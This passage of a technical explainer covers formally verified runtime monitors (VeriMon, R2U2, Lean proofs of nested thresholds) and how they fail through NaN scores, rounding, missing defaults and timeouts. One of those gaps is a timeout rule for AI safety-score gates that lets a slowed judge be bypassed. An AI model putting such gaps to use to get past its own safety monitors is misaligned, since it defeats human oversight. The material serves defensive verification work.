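After corrections, the solver proved every assertion. But the solver can only find mistakes that contradict something the engineers wrote down. In the drone example, Baumeister and colleagues measure the distance from the end of the runway. If they mean the far end, the braking rule stops every take-off at the start, when the drone is slow, on the ground and far from that end. Both assertions would still hold, because neither requires that the drone can take off.

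Assumptions can also fail in flight. If wind pushes a landing drone out of its area at 150 metres, the monitor may trigger both the parachute and the go-around. Baumeister and colleagues have the monitor check its assumptions during flight, and check an assertion only after an assumption fails. Compared with checking everything at every step, this took 8% to 64% less time in tests where every assumption held, and 19% to 34% more when every reading violated an assumption.

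### From a proof to a running program

The solver's proof concerns the Lola specification, and engineers still have to trust the program that runs it. VeriMon removes part of this need for trust. Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues presented it in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019). They wrote a monitoring algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, proved that its reports match the meaning of the rule it monitors, and used Isabelle to export it as an OCaml program.

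The VeriMon paper's worked example, retold with payments, requires each payment to have a matching confirmation one or two days later. Customers d and e pay on day 1, d's confirmation comes on day 2, and e's comes on day 5. The deadline passes on day 3, but VeriMon gets the time only from incoming events, so it reports e's payment when the events of day 5 arrive. Without an event after the deadline, it would never report the violation. The theorem guarantees that VeriMon eventually reports a violation once the events have settled it, assuming that events keep arriving with ever later times.

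VeriMon lists the items that break a rule, so it can only handle rules for which that list is finite. It also needs a deadline for anything that has to happen in the future. Its definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines. Users must trust Isabelle's export, the OCaml compiler, some 130 lines of unproved connecting code, and the parsers that read rules and logs. These parsers come from MonPoly, an older unverified monitor. On one test rule, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000.

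A slow monitor that has been proved correct can still help to test a fast one that has no proof. Schneider and colleagues generated thousands of random rules, compared the two monitors' outputs, and found two errors in MonPoly, the fast one. MonPoly sometimes reported a violation at a position after the end of the log, and a heavily optimised part of its code handled one kind of rule wrongly.

VeriMon reports only violations, but the monitor in *Verified Online Monitoring for Metric Temporal Logic with Lattice-based Quantitative Semantics* outputs the margin by which a system obeys a rule. Chattopadhyay and Mamouras proved in Coq that this output equals the rule's robustness at every step. The rules may refer only to the past, so each margin is final as soon as the monitor computes it. The proof doesn't cover the line of code that compares the margin with a threshold, which has to be written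 separately.

Coq exported this monitor to OCaml as well. The verified monitor was generally faster than Reelay, an unverified tool, but at least ten times slower than an unverified monitor written in Rust. Chattopadhyay and Mamouras used the verified monitor to find bugs in Reelay. They acknowledge that small onboard computers would struggle to run OCaml.

In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote the monitor R2U2 from C into a form of Rust that needs no operating system. R2U2 has flown on small spacecraft and rockets. They proved on paper that the algorithm for each built-in logical operator is correct. Then they checked the code of 25 operators with Verus, a tool that passes Rust code and its stated conditions to a solver.

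The paper proofs revealed that R2U2's internal queues had never worked properly. A queue with one slot always looked empty to the component reading it, and earlier versions hid the fault by giving each queue two spare slots. Verus found places where integers could overflow. If an 8-bit integer holds a hazard score, 100 + 100 wraps round to −56, which is below any sensible threshold, so the monitor would not halt the system. Aurandt and colleagues changed the arithmetic so that a sum that is too large stays at the maximum (127 in this example), and added a flag that reports the overflow.

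Verus could not verify several parts of the code, including those that use floating-point numbers, the format computers normally use for fractions. The proofs also don't cover the separate program that translates rules for R2U2. The logic allows only bounded time windows. The proofs did not slow the monitor down. The new version ran 1.5 to 10.5 times as fast as the C version, mostly because it needs fewer instructions. On a small 48 MHz processor, it took 2.5 to 8 milliseconds per time step.

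### Nested halts in Lean

None of these theorems compares two thresholds, but such a theorem is easy to write. The following Lean code proves nested halts for a safety score:

```lean
theorem nested_halts (score a b : Nat)
    (stricter : a ≤ b)
    (stopped : score < a) :
    score < b :=
  Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le stopped stricter
```

The first line names the theorem and its three numbers. "Nat" means the whole numbers from 0 up, so a score of 0.55 could be written as 55. The second line assumes that b is at least as strict as a, and the third that the monitor with threshold a stops the output. The fourth line is the claim that the monitor with threshold b stops it too. The last line proves this from the two assumptions, using a fact from Lean's library that if x < y and y ≤ z, then x < z.

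A second theorem shows that a stricter monitor stops a whole run no later:

```lean
theorem halts_no_later (s : Nat → Nat) (a b t : Nat)
    (stricter : a ≤ b)
    (stopped : ∃ i : Nat, i ≤ t ∧ s i < a) :
    ∃ i : Nat, i ≤ t ∧ s i < b :=
  match stopped with
  | ⟨i, early, low⟩ => ⟨i, early, nested_halts (s i) a b stricter low⟩
```

Here s gives the score at each step. The third line is the assumption that some step i, no later than t, scored below a, and the fourth is the conclusion that the same holds for b. The "match" line splits the assumption into its parts, and the last line takes step i and applies the first theorem to its score.

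The first line makes the open-loop assumption by letting s depend only on the step number. In a closed loop, the scores also depend on the threshold, so s would need the threshold as a second input. The theorem would then assume something about the scores at threshold a and conclude something about the scores at threshold b. Lean would reject the proof because nothing connects the two.

### The theorems of SC-NeuroCore

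A monitor can come with Lean proofs that establish very little. SC-NeuroCore is a project for neural-network chips that compute with random streams of bits. Its hardware monitor halts the chip when a safety score called coherence falls below a limit. SC-NeuroCore's *Formal Proofs*, the project's own documentation rather than a reviewed paper, lists three proved theorems:

- `monitor_soundness` states that the monitor stays silent exactly when coherence is at least the limit. The file defines halting as coherence below the limit, so this restates the definition.
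- `safe_transition` states that if coherence is at or above the limit and does not fall, it remains there. A monitor is only necessary because coherence may fall.
- `lif_membrane_bounded` states that the voltage of a model neuron never exceeds its maximum.

None of the theorems is about changing the limit. `safe_transition` compares the later coherence with the earlier limit. If coherence rises from 60 to 65 while the limit rises from 50 to 70, the theorem holds, but the monitor still halts the chip.

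The file also contains three axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Two are ordinary algebra that the project plans to prove later with a larger library. The third, as written in the documentation, is that every whole number n lies between −d and d for any positive d, which is false for n = 2 and d = 1. Adding that formula to Lean as an axiom would let Lean prove any statement. The version in the code appears to be harmless but empty, because its conclusion is also one of its assumptions.

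In April 2026, the proofs passed the project's automatic check. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so this result supports only the three theorems. The developers disclose the axioms in the documentation. They also state there that they compared the Lean file with the hardware design by hand, so no proof connects the two.

### A score that is not a number

Although `monitor_soundness` is trivial for whole numbers, it is false for floating-point numbers. These include a special value called "not a number", or NaN, which results from calculations such as 0 divided by 0. Testing whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to anything always gives "false". Two conditions that look equivalent therefore behave differently:

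| Safety score | Halt if score < 0.5 | Halt unless score ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | halts | halts |
| 0.8 | continues | continues |
| NaN | continues | halts |

With the condition in the middle column, the monitor lets a NaN score through at every threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't help. The nested halts property still holds, because the looser monitor didn't stop the NaN either. For a hazard score, the safe condition is "halt unless score < threshold".

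The DLR monitor that chooses between a laser and a camera could have this problem. It divides the laser's rating by the sum of both ratings and trusts a sensor if its share is at least 0.5. If both ratings are 0, both shares are NaN and the monitor trusts neither sensor. The complete specification assumes that the readings behind each rating are not all zero, so the proof is valid but doesn't cover the case where both sensors fail in this way.

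NaN also breaks an assumption of the Coq theorem. The theorem covers any set of values whose max and min operations obey certain laws, one of which is that min(x, max(x, y)) always equals x. If both operations return NaN whenever they receive it, then for x = 3 and y = NaN the result is NaN instead of 3. Chattopadhyay and Mamouras ran their experiments with 64-bit floating-point numbers, so their proof applies to those runs only if no NaN occurred.

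A single NaN can disable a monitor for a whole run. Suppose the monitor stores the first score as the lowest so far and replaces it whenever a new score is lower. If the first score is NaN, no later score counts as lower, so the stored value stays NaN and never falls below the threshold.

### Rounding, missing scores and timeouts

Rounding causes smaller errors. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 stops an output with that score, which should just pass. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.99999999 rounds to 1, so a monitor with that threshold stops every score below 1. If rounding keeps thresholds in order, a monitor with a higher threshold still stops everything that one with a lower threshold stops, but two different thresholds may round to the same value.

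Sometimes a monitor receives no score, for example because the scoring model has crashed. Programmers often substitute a default value. For a safety score between 0 and 1, a default of 0 stops the output at any threshold above 0, while a default of 1 lets it through at every normal threshold. In Lean, a programmer can declare the score as `Option Nat`, meaning either a number or nothing. If the definition of halting then handles these cases separately, Lean rejects it unless it covers both.

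A score may also arrive too late. If a gate lets an action proceed after waiting two seconds for the judge, anyone who can slow the judge can get past every threshold. If the gate holds the action instead, a slow judge blocks harmless work. The theorems about nested halts don't cover timing, so the developer has to specify and check this behaviour separately.

### Whether the score tracks harm

A program can match its theorem exactly and still monitor the wrong thing. Raising the lowest threshold of the faulty fuel monitor from 10% to 20% would have added warnings only while the tank was at least 80% full. The halts would have nested correctly, and an assertion that every 10% warning comes with the 25% and 50% warnings would have passed. The solver caught the error because the engineers had assumed that fuel only decreases and had asserted that a warning, once on, stays on.

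Engineers can write such assertions about fuel because they know how it should behave. But nobody has a formula that separates a chatbot's harmful answers from its harmless ones, so there is no precise statement for Lean or a solver to check. A proof can establish that the monitor stops every answer scoring below 0.7, but tests on labelled examples are needed to find out whether those answers are the harmful ones.
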